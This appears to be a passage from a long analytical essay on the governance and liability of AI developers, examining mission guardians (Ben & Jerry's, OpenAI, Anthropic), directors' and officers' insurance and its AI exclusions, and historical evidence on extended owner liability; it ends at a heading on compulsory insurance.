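In May 2026, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter argued in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that investors should be able to dismiss a mission guardian. They count only three companies that have given self-appointed guardians power over investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which did so more than two decades earlier.

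Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for what they called a "double dip" of profits and people. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half of their peak value. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed in the deal to an independent board of 11 directors. Unilever appointed two. The other nine chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

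Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. The governing documents described the mission as progressive but nonpartisan and listed 11 priorities for it, such as sustainable farming, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows.

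For about twenty years the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. The board says, for example, that Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected that closing it would devastate the local economy. The directors considered suing Unilever at times but did not.

The public dispute concerned Israel. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had held a license since the late 1980s to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and in territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board, led by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Zinger kept selling there, and apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company to discriminate between customers by location.

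On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling in the territories was inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's license at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board, which had wanted a statement without that promise, told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position and accused Unilever of breaking the acquisition agreement.

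Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and Zinger sued. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into struggling companies and pushes for changes, urged Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced two months later that he would retire.

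By then Unilever had settled with Zinger. In June 2022 it gave him the rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The independent directors sued Unilever the following month. They settled that December and sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement.

In June 2025 Unilever stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that the foundation's trustees were resisting oversight. Unilever finished moving its ice cream brands into a separate company that December. Ben & Jerry's removed Mittal the same month, and most of the independent directors have since left.

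### The argument for a power of dismissal

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Zinger began with a license that was about to expire and ended up with permanent rights.

They trace the problem to the guardians' lack of accountability. Investors can replace a director who loses them money and tie her pay to the share price. Nobody can design a comparable bonus for benefiting humanity, because people disagree about what that requires and how to measure it. Nor can anyone replace guardians who choose their own successors. Guardians may therefore do too little for the mission or take a costly stand that sets it back.

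Fried and Reiter see OpenAI as a second case of double trouble. In their account, its directors risked wiping out the investors when they dismissed Altman in 2023, at least partly for safety reasons. After his return, several of the company's most safety-minded researchers left to start possible competitors.

Fried and Reiter suggest that Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis perhaps because a supermajority of its stockholders could dismiss the guardians. This power limits how much the guardians can cost investors, which makes the company a less risky investment. It should also discourage guardians from starting a fight they would lose. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "partly insulated" and accept that they are more likely to do too little. They do not know whether society is better off with the fully insulated guardians at OpenAI.

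### How much three companies can show

Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians whom investors could not dismiss, and both had a crisis. But even if such guardians caused a crisis at only one company in three, there would be a one-in-nine chance of seeing one at both. Ben & Jerry's also went two decades without an open conflict, longer than many ordinary boards do. Anthropic's record is even weaker evidence, because its trust had had little time to cause trouble when Fried and Reiter published their paper, having held the right to elect a board majority for only about three months.

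The losses at Ben & Jerry's are also hard to attribute. Unilever was worth about $150 billion in July 2021, and its shares fell as much as 6% as it reported disappointing results and warned of rising costs. The boycott may have contributed, but nobody can confidently attribute most of the $10 billion to it. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers.

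Whether the directors defeated their own mission depends on what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict was never part of the company's historical mission and was partisan. They still judge the directors by whether the boycott succeeded, because that is how the directors understood the mission. The directors failed to end the sales, but they won some concessions. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds for at least ten years. It later blocked the recipients Mittal chose for the $5 million, and the board claims Unilever did not keep the almond commitment either.

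The case may also be better evidence about weak guardians than about strong ones. The board could announce a boycott but could not carry it out, because Unilever controlled the business and could hand Zinger the rights he needed. Anthropic's trust chooses a majority of the board that governs the whole company. Its directors could hold back a model, so they would be less likely to suffer for a decision that had no effect.

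The comparison is weakest on the size of the harm. If Ben & Jerry's guardians had done nothing, slightly more ice cream would have been on sale in disputed territory. In the worked example, an AI developer's guardians might prevent $20 trillion of harm. If each release that goes well is worth $500 billion to society, guardians could block 40 harmless releases for every disaster they prevented and society would break even, although shareholders would probably consider those guardians disastrous. Investors' losses alone therefore don't show that guardians have failed. Fried and Reiter agree, which is why they put so much weight on the damage to the mission.

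Letting shareholders dismiss the guardians also weakens the guardians when they are needed. At an 8% probability of disaster, shareholders in the example would still gain $12 billion on average from a release that cost society about $1.5 trillion, so they would have reason to dismiss guardians who blocked it. Above 9.1%, they would oppose the release themselves. If a simple majority of profit-seeking shareholders could dismiss the guardians at once, the guardians would prevent almost no releases except those the shareholders would have prevented anyway.

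A high threshold makes investors' power to remove the guardians much less harmful. Owners of the whole market would lose from the release at any probability above about 1.6%, so they would have reason to vote against removal, and under an 85% rule they could block it if they held more than 15% of the votes. Investors could still remove guardians who had become corrupt or incompetent, if nearly all investors agreed. But a vote might come too late to stop a bad decision, and index funds would have to judge the danger of a model they had never seen.

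November's share sale is some evidence against the idea that investors need this protection. The public paid about $93.5 billion for Class A shares, whose holders cannot outvote the founders or dismiss the trust on their own. Buyers may have trusted the founders, who had about $20 billion each at stake, to protect the share price. They may also have thought the trust too weak to worry about. Either way, Fried and Reiter's prediction that few companies will choose fully insulated guardians could be right for reasons other than investors' fears, such as founders' wish to keep control.

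Fried and Reiter's argument about competition is stronger. If only one or two developers have guardians, others will rush to take the business those guardians give up. The guardians may then prevent little harm, as with any company that holds back while a rival goes ahead. Fried and Reiter conclude that regulators should not rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily. The competition argument supports that conclusion even if one doubts their reading of Ben & Jerry's.

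### The pull of money and talent

Most critics worry that guardians will do too little. Some legal scholars describe an "amoral drift", in which a company founded for a social purpose slides back toward ordinary profit-seeking because it depends on people who want profits. Some think the drift may be inevitable. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who wrote of OpenAI in 2023 that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" while a company needs so much cash.

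The drift can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A company that gives up a profitable release loses revenue and may have to accept worse terms from its next investors. Its managers therefore try to avoid such sacrifices, perhaps by signing contracts that make a delay expensive or by writing safety rules they expect to meet. If a guardian sees the company only after these choices, caution costs far more than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, and its trustees have no authority over the strategy that produced them.

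Employees can push in the same direction. The critics call those with shares "superstakeholders", because the company cannot operate without them and a higher share price makes them richer. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees threatened to leave while many were about to sell shares. Anthropic's employees also have some formal power. They vote on certain protections and can apparently join the founders in overruling the trust. Many may have joined because they care about safety, and could support a trustee who warned of a danger. But since the listing, they can also check every trading day how much money a delay has cost them.

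OpenAI's removal of its profit caps fits the theory of drift well. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos fits less well, because the company gave up sales of its most capable model. But the delay was short and may have helped the company commercially. A sacrifice with no commercial benefit would be better evidence against the theory.

The trust's silence is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the trustees never publicly oppose a release, the company may be behaving well, the trustees may be settling their objections in private, or they may have stopped objecting. Publishing the trust agreement and a record of what the trustees asked for and how management answered would help outsiders tell which explanation is right.

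The same company could experience both drift and the overreach that Fried and Reiter fear. Trustees whose main tool is replacing directors may let many small risks pass because none seems to justify a crisis, then cause a crisis when they finally act. A standing right to delay any release for 90 days would let them intervene earlier. Investors would have less reason to fight over a delay than over the chief executive's job, and the trustees would have time to bring in the technical experts they lack.

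## Insurance for directors and officers

A Delaware court can order a director who approves a dangerous release to pay damages out of her own savings if she breached her duty of loyalty, for example by ignoring repeated warnings about safety. She will very rarely have to, because nearly every large company buys directors' and officers' insurance (D&O insurance), which pays defence costs, settlements and damages when someone sues the company's leaders. The law professors Baker and Griffith (2007) cite a 2005 survey in which every listed company that responded in the United States and Canada had this insurance.

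### Who pays which claim

D&O insurance is separate from the third-party liability insurance that would pay a disaster's victims. It also differs from indemnification, the company's own promise to cover its leaders' legal costs and often their settlements. That promise is worth little if the company goes bankrupt. Under Delaware law, a company can indemnify only leaders who acted in good faith, and *Director Essentials*, a guide from the National Association of Corporate Directors, notes that indemnification generally doesn't cover damages for disloyalty. In a suit on the company's behalf, the company can normally pay the directors' lawyers but not their settlement, because the settlement is owed to the company itself.

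A D&O policy usually has three parts. Side A pays directors and officers when the company cannot indemnify them, because the law forbids it or the company has no money. Side B repays the company for what it spends on indemnifying them. Side C covers the company itself, but if the company is listed, this usually applies only to securities suits, in which investors claim that the company misled them. The three parts often share one limit, and lawyers' bills count toward it.

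A disaster traced to an AI model could lead to at least four kinds of lawsuit:

| Who sues | Whom they sue | Main source of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | The company | Third-party liability insurance, then the company's assets |
| Victims | A director | The company's indemnity, if it can still pay |
| Investors who say the company hid the danger | The company and its leaders | Sides B and C, or Side A for individuals if the company is bankrupt |
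| Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors | Side A |

The rows for victims don't list D&O insurance because it normally doesn't cover bodily injury or property damage, which companies insure separately. If the family of someone killed in an engineered pandemic sued a director personally, the director's D&O insurer would probably refuse to pay.

Coverage for shareholders' suits over the same deaths depends on the wording of the policy's bodily injury exclusion. Some exclusions apply only to claims "for" bodily injury, so a suit over the company's lost value remains covered. Others apply to any claim "arising out of" bodily injury, which an insurer could use to deny coverage for the shareholders' suit.

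The exclusion for fraud usually applies only after a court has made a final ruling that the person committed a deliberate fraud or crime, and a settlement avoids that ruling. Directors accused of knowingly breaking California's SB 53 could therefore settle with the insurer's money. In *RSUI v. Murdock*, a 2021 case about the food company Dole, Delaware's Supreme Court held that the state's public policy does not forbid insuring directors against fraud.

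D&O policies generally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the underlying decision took place. A board could therefore approve a release while fully insured, then lose that coverage if its insurer excluded AI at the next renewal, before anyone sued. Directors can reduce this risk by notifying the insurer early of circumstances that might lead to a claim, but this means admitting that something may have gone wrong.

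### One dollar of the Boeing settlement

Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the Boeing case. One of the lead plaintiffs called it Delaware's largest settlement of an oversight claim, according to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' insurance.

The directors' insurers paid the settlement to Boeing, after fees and expenses, according to OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021). Boeing had bought the policy, so the premiums came from its shareholders. As usual in a derivative suit, none of the money went to the pension funds that sued. If fees and expenses took 15 cents of each dollar, Boeing kept 85 cents, and an investor with 1% of its shares gained less than a cent. The victims' families received none of the settlement. The directors contributed nothing to it and admitted no wrongdoing.

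Insurers can later recover some of what they pay out by raising premiums for Boeing and other companies, in which case shareholders pay again. Boeing also agreed to adopt new safety and oversight measures, which may have been worth more to passengers than the money was to shareholders.

Directors occasionally pay settlements themselves. After the telecommunications company WorldCom collapsed in an accounting fraud, 12 former outside directors paid $24.75 million of their own money in a 2005 settlement. New York's state pension fund led that case and insisted on personal payments, but it accepted insurers' money in the Boeing case, which it also helped lead. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched 25 years of cases against American public companies and found only 13 in which outside directors had paid anything themselves.

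### Whether cover makes directors less careful

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose an outside director of the developer in the worked example has $5 million of its shares and $10 million of other savings. A successful release would raise the value of her shares by $500,000. If a disaster would cost her only the shares, she would favor release up to a 9.1% probability of disaster, the same as other shareholders. If a disaster were certain to cost her the other savings too, her limit would be 3.2%. Full insurance would bring her limit back to 9.1%.

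The opposite argument is that insurance gives an outsider a reason to watch the company. An insurer can charge a careless board more, require changes before selling it a policy, or refuse to cover it. In *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith explain why economists would expect insurers to monitor the companies they cover. Monitoring reduces the claims an insurer pays. It also gives shareholders something useful for their premiums, since diversified shareholders hardly need insurance against lawsuits at one company. And because the insurer has its own money at stake, others have some reason to trust its judgment.

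An insurer with many clients might pay for safety work that none of them would fund alone. The research organisation LawAI makes this argument about insuring AI companies. It compares such an insurer to one that covers a whole neighbourhood and so gains more than any single homeowner from making the neighbourhood safer.

But a D&O insurer has no financial stake in losses above its policy limits. If insurers had sold the developer $500 million of cover, and a disaster would use all of it, the $30 billion safeguard would save them $5 million on average by cutting the risk from 2% to 1%. They would have even less reason than shareholders to want it. An insurer could still ask for cheap precautions, such as a board committee on safety or a rule that directors must receive test results.

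### What insurers told Baker and Griffith

Baker and Griffith interviewed about 40 people in the business, including brokers and underwriters (who decide whom to insure and at what price). They found that D&O insurers neither required nor provided measures to prevent losses. Property and workers' compensation insurers, by contrast, often make such measures a condition of cover. The D&O insurers also let clients choose their own lawyers and did not manage the defence (Insurance Journal, 2007).

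The insurers did try to base prices on risk. *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, Baker and Griffith's other paper from the same research, reports that underwriters asked about a company's culture and its managers' character as well as its accounts. This supports part of the argument for insurance, but a premium is a small cost for a large company, and the managers who decide how much risk to take don't pay it.

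Baker and Griffith attribute the lack of monitoring partly to who buys the policy. Managers choose it and benefit from it, so an insurer that demanded unwelcome changes could lose their business to one that asked only for the premium. They conclude that D&O insurance weakens the deterrent effect of shareholder lawsuits. Their interviews are good evidence of what insurers did in the early 2000s, but they cannot measure how much more risk insured managers took. The lawsuits that worried those insurers were also mostly about misleading investors.

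High premiums can also lead a company to drop its insurance, leaving no insurer to monitor it. In April 2020 Tesla told shareholders that it had not renewed its D&O policy because the premiums quoted were disproportionately high. Elon Musk, its chief executive, promised to provide similar cover himself for a year. The high premiums may have been a useful warning about the company, but directors then depended on Musk, whom they were supposed to supervise, for their protection.

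### Acquisitions, accounting and changes in the law

Researchers have studied D&O insurance in Canada because many listed companies there disclosed how much they bought, which American companies rarely do. In *Directors' and officers' liability insurance and acquisition outcomes* (2011), Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou studied takeovers by companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange between 2002 and 2008. When a company with more cover announced a takeover, its share price tended to do worse. Such companies also paid higher takeover premiums and appeared to gain less from combining with the businesses they bought.

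In *Managerial legal liability coverage and earnings conservatism* (2008), Hyeesoo Chung and Jinyoung Wynn found a similar pattern in accounting. Canadian companies whose managers had more protection from legal liability were slower to recognise bad news in their reported profits.

Both results fit the moral hazard argument, but they could also arise because managers who already plan something risky have reason to buy more insurance. Researchers can adjust for observable differences between companies, but they cannot observe what managers privately expect.

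Changes in the law avoid much of this problem because a legislature changes the rules for many companies at once. Nevada greatly reduced directors' and officers' personal liability in 2001. In *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (2014), Dain Donelson and Christopher Yust compared companies incorporated there with companies elsewhere and found that the Nevada companies lost value and performed worse after the change.

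Research on another set of laws suggests the opposite. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder for shareholders to sue on a company's behalf by requiring them to ask the board to act first. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso, 2021) compares how companies changed after their state passed such a law with how companies changed over the same period in states that had not yet passed one. Companies with more protection from these lawsuits spent more on research and produced more patents.

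The two findings are compatible because managers who fear lawsuits less may both waste more of shareholders' money and attempt more ambitious projects. At an AI developer, those projects could produce a better medicine or a more dangerous model. But these studies measured profits, share prices and patents, and the ones based on legal changes examined changes in liability rather than insurance. They show that managers respond to legal protection, but not how many accidents it causes.

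### Insurers begin to exclude AI

For years, insurers covered many losses from AI because their policies did not mention it. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers call this "silent AI", and compares it to the hacking losses that insurers ended up covering twenty years ago. He thinks insurers' concern about AI losses is reasonable, since one badly adjusted AI system on a production line could let thousands of defective products through before anyone noticed. Insurers have little past data for pricing such losses.

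In January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) describes three of them in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) from general liability policies. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies covering a company's products. The exclusions define generative AI to include any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code. The broadest exclusion would remove a small part of the cover held by a bank with a chatbot, but most of the cover that matters to the company that built the chatbot's model.

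These forms apply to general liability insurance, so they affect compensation for victims rather than protection for directors. But in 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for several products, including D&O insurance. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A policy with that exclusion would give an AI developer's directors almost no protection, so they would have little reason to accept one.

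State regulators normally review new policy wording before insurers can use it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Jergler that more insurers were filing to use Verisk's three forms, probably in preparation for adopting them. Regulators have less influence over the largest risks, because companies often insure those in the "surplus lines" market, where insurers generally don't need approval for their wording.

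By November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses had not checked whether theirs had one, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh has an interest in keeping cover available because brokers earn money by arranging it, but Doyle is probably right that broad exclusions could lead to disputes. For example, if an employee edits a chatbot's bad advice and sends it to a customer, it isn't obvious whether any resulting loss arises out of AI.

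Insurers can discourage risk by refusing cover, but a blanket exclusion is a poor way to do it. It applies equally to a developer that tests its models for months and one that barely tests them, so neither can get better terms by being careful.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

OpenAI obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to a newspaper report summarised by Carrier Management (2025). Another source said the amount was much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in lawsuits. Even $300 million is 0.035% of the $852 billion at which investors later valued the company. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build models.

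Anthropic has told investors that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoFact says it is unclear how much of Anthropic's copyright settlement the company is paying with its own money. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus disclosed rising directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs, a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, and promises to indemnify others with no upper limit. Neither company has published its D&O coverage limits, so outsiders cannot tell how well either company's directors are protected.

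D&O insurance may not help much in the early stages of an investigation. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere* (2026) advises directors that most policies do not pay a company's defence costs in an informal inquiry, but typically pay those of individual directors and officers in an investigation by the securities regulator.

OpenAI has also considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive keeps the developer's own money at risk, so it creates less moral hazard than an outside insurer that does no monitoring. But it adds no outside money. If a disaster cost more than the developer had put into the captive, victims would be no better off than if the developer had kept that money in the bank, except that other creditors might find it harder to reach in a captive.

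Since 2022 Delaware has let companies use captives to insure their directors as well. If Boeing had done this, the settlement money would have gone from Boeing's captive to Boeing, less the lawyers' share. The statute requires a captive's policy to exclude deliberate fraud and knowing violations of the law, once a court has finally established them. It also requires the company to tell shareholders before a captive pays to settle a suit brought on the company's behalf.

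### Whether personal exposure could deter a catastrophe

If seven directors each had $10 million and lost all of it, the $70 million would compensate for only 0.00035% of the harm from a $20 trillion disaster. The threat of losing that money could still deter a director, because she weighs her possible loss against her own gain from the release, however large the harm to everyone else.

A director who owns no shares, as may be true of one chosen by Anthropic's trust, would gain little from a release, so even a small risk to her savings could persuade her to oppose it. If a founder with $20 billion in the company and $1 billion elsewhere simply weighed gains and losses by their probability, putting her other wealth at risk would lower the highest risk she would accept only from 9.1% to 8.7%. Fear of losing everything might make her more cautious, but personal exposure would still tend to have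 the most effect on directors with the least to gain.

The law matters more than the insurance, because the business judgment rule would probably protect informed directors even after a disastrous release. Even without insurance, the outside director with $5 million of shares would accept up to an 8.3% chance of disaster if she had a one-in-twenty chance of losing her savings after one. Banning D&O insurance would therefore change little unless courts or lawmakers also made it easier to hold directors liable, for instance by forbidding boards to knowingly exceed a set level of risk.

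Germany has tried a milder measure. Since 2009, executives insured by a German stock corporation have had to bear at least 10% of any loss themselves, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual pay. They may buy separate insurance for that share, and many do. Even if they didn't, the rule would be too weak to deter a large gamble. Suppose a manager has options that would earn her $10 million from a successful release and nothing otherwise. If she were certain to lose $1.5 million after a disaster, she would still gain on average from a release with up to an 87% chance of one.

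Exposing directors to much greater personal losses would also have drawbacks. Cautious people might refuse to join an AI developer's board, leaving the seats to those who worry less about the danger. Those who did join might ask fewer questions to avoid receiving a written warning.

Lawmakers may not let directors' exposure to liability last either. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, liable for approving its sale after about two hours' discussion. The ruling alarmed directors at a time when D&O insurance was already becoming expensive and hard to find. The next year, Delaware began to allow exculpation clauses, which let a company shield its directors from damages for breaching their duty of care.

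## What happened where owners had to pay for more of the harm

Directors have too little money to pay for a catastrophe, so proposals to widen liability would mostly make shareholders, insurers or rival developers pay. Lawmakers have already tried versions of these ideas on factories, banks, oil companies and nuclear plants. The best evidence comes from harms common enough to measure, such as toxic waste and abandoned wells, so that evidence is harder to apply to a disaster that has never happened.

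### Parent companies and toxic waste

A company that owns another company also has limited liability. If a chemical group puts a polluting plant into a subsidiary and the cleanup costs more than the subsidiary owns, the group normally loses only the subsidiary.

The American Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency charge a toxic site's owners and operators for its cleanup, which costs about $43 million on average. Congress did not say when a parent company counts as an operator. Appeals courts in some regions held parents responsible if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts elsewhere held them responsible only if they had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is an operator only if it helped run the polluting facility itself. Appointing the subsidiary's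 directors or approving its budget was not enough. The ruling gave parents new protection in the regions where control had been enough and changed little elsewhere.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this difference to study what happens when owners have less to lose. Over the next five years, plants in the stricter regions released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground, relative to plants elsewhere. The study covered 6,953 parent companies and controlled for trends at each parent and in the use of each chemical.

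The plants made 15% to 17% fewer of the changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution, which is equivalent to skipping the safeguard in the worked example. They did not produce measurably more goods or employ more people.

The increase Akey and Appel found also follows the pattern the theory predicts. It was concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, whose bills a parent might have had to pay. It was larger when the parent was itself in financial trouble, and when its executives' pay rose with the volatility of its shares, as pay in options does. Investors seem to have recognized that the case mattered to parent companies, because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing.

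This is strong evidence that limited liability affects spending on safety, although the effect is modest. Other laws still regulated waste at working plants, which may have limited the increase. Managers know they are producing waste and can expect somebody to find it in the ground later, but they may respond less to a small chance of a disaster they find hard to imagine.

Some leading AI developers have parent companies. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX owns xAI. If a model from a subsidiary with few assets caused a disaster, victims might recover only what the subsidiary owned. A law that made parent companies liable would give victims access to much more money without making ordinary shareholders liable, but it would not affect independent developers such as Anthropic.

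### Double liability at banks

Before the Great Depression, many American bank shareholders could lose more than they had invested. Under double liability, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 might have to pay up to another $100 if the bank failed and could not repay its depositors. By 1930 the rule applied to all national banks and to state-chartered banks in 34 states.

*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared state-chartered banks under double liability with those under ordinary limited liability. The results suggest that banks took less risk under double liability, but that double liability did not guarantee stability when many banks were in trouble at once.

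States that chose double liability may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their banks. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, therefore compared New York, which imposed double liability on state-chartered banks, with neighboring New Jersey, which did not. National banks had double liability in both states, so they served as a check on other differences between the states. Between 1925 and 1929, double liability did not measurably increase the cash or capital that banks held.

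Anderson and colleagues think depositors' behavior may explain this. When shareholders must help repay deposits, depositors have less reason to watch the bank and withdraw their money if it takes risks. During the Depression, banks without double liability lost an average of 2.75 percentage points more of their deposits every six months than banks with it. Double liability may therefore have made depositors less watchful while making shareholders more careful.

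The people an AI developer might harm have no deposits to withdraw, so extra liability could not make them less watchful. The disappointing result from New York and New Jersey is therefore less relevant to AI than to banking.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) gives better evidence about personal exposure, using New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Creditors could traditionally collect a husband's debts from the property his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property for couples who married later, so two bankers in similar jobs could have very different amounts at stake depending on when they married. Banks whose managers had married after a law changed borrowed more, admitted losses later and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest where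 the law had protected the most wealth.

Few bankers are likely to have chosen their wedding date with their bank's lending in mind, so this comparison is more convincing than one between states. It also shows that managers' personal exposure to losses in ordinary years affected how banks fared in a severe crisis. But a banker's household could lose an amount that mattered to a small local bank, whereas an AI founder's wealth outside the company would be tiny compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

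Double liability would help only partly in the worked example, in which a $1 trillion developer risks $20 trillion of harm. In a disaster, shareholders would lose their shares and also have to pay an amount equal to the company's market value. The highest probability of disaster they would accept would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%, so they would still favor a release with a 2% chance of disaster. The $30 billion safeguard would be worth $21 billion to them, nearly twice as much as before, but they still wouldn't buy it. They would buy it under triple liability, which would raise its value to $31 billion.

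### Making shareholders pay in proportion

The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman made a more ambitious proposal in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). If a company could not fully pay the people it had injured, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their shares. Someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the unpaid damages, regardless of how much the other shareholders could pay. Limited liability would still apply to debts such as bank loans, because lenders can protect themselves by contract.

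If the shareholders in the worked example could actually pay for the harm, they would accept at most a 0.5% chance of disaster, which is also society's limit when the company's earnings are the only benefit. The idea has some precedent, since California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931.

Suppose Anthropic caused an AI catastrophe that did $16 trillion of harm, and could pay $250 billion of it. An investor with 100 shares would owe about $87,000, and each co-founder about $210 billion. In the worked example, a fund with $1 trillion of assets that held 5% of the developer would owe about $950 billion, which is everything it owned apart from that stake.

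Few large institutions would keep shares on those terms. In a 1992 reply, the law professor Joseph Grundfest argued that shares would pass to investors whom courts could not reach or who had nothing else to lose. The owners would then be as judgment-proof as the company. Double liability at banks may have had a milder version of this problem, since Anderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it became less effective in the 1920s as share ownership spread.

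Even so, the threat of liability could be useful before a disaster. A pension fund that might owe ten times its investment would want to know how a developer tests its models, and might refuse to buy the shares. The developer would then find it harder to raise money for more capable models. Lawmakers could also limit the extra liability to an amount that investors could pay. This would weaken the deterrent, but investors would have less reason to sell their shares to people who could pay nothing.

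### Bonds for Texas oil wells

When an oil company goes bankrupt, the state may have to seal its old wells, which can leak into groundwater. In June 2001 Texas passed a law that required every operator to guarantee part of the cost of sealing its wells, typically by buying a bond. The bond's seller promises to pay the state if the operator does not. The seller sets the price based on the operator's finances and safety record, so a company with a history of violations has to pay more or may not find a seller.

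Operators had to comply when they renewed their annual licenses, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state's regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare companies that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need it yet. He found that small companies left the industry at an unusually high rate:

| Companies, by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
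|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

(Each year runs from March to the following February.)

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small drillers that left had the worst environmental records. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that production may have been doing more harm than good.

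Environmental results improved too. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the requirement and about three a month afterward. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly 23%, mainly because small drillers committed fewer.

Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by about 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51%. Blowouts are rare and sudden, so they are more like an AI disaster than abandoned wells are. But he could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so this result is less certain than the one for abandoned wells.

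The bonds did not permanently solve the problem. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, unsealed wells whose operators have gone out of business, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). One reason is that the bonds were small. The 2002 rules let an operator with ten or fewer wells post a bond of $25,000, but sealing a single well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were too small to cover the average cost of sealing an orphan well in 11 of the 13 states it examined.

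Companies can also sell wells before they have to pay to seal them. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of four states by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman. Idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later, and wells owned by small companies were especially likely to stay unsealed. Some of these sales made sense, because small companies can run old wells more cheaply and keep them producing for longer. But the pattern also suggests that large companies sold wells to avoid paying to seal them. An AI developer could similarly sell an old model to a company with few assets, unless the law kept the original developer liable.

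Requiring a large bond from AI developers might also drive out startups whose models pose little danger, while the leading companies carried on. In Texas, the companies that could not afford a bond caused much of the damage, but in AI the developers with the most money build the most capable models. A sensible rule would therefore apply only to models above some level of capability.

### Compulsory insurance for AI

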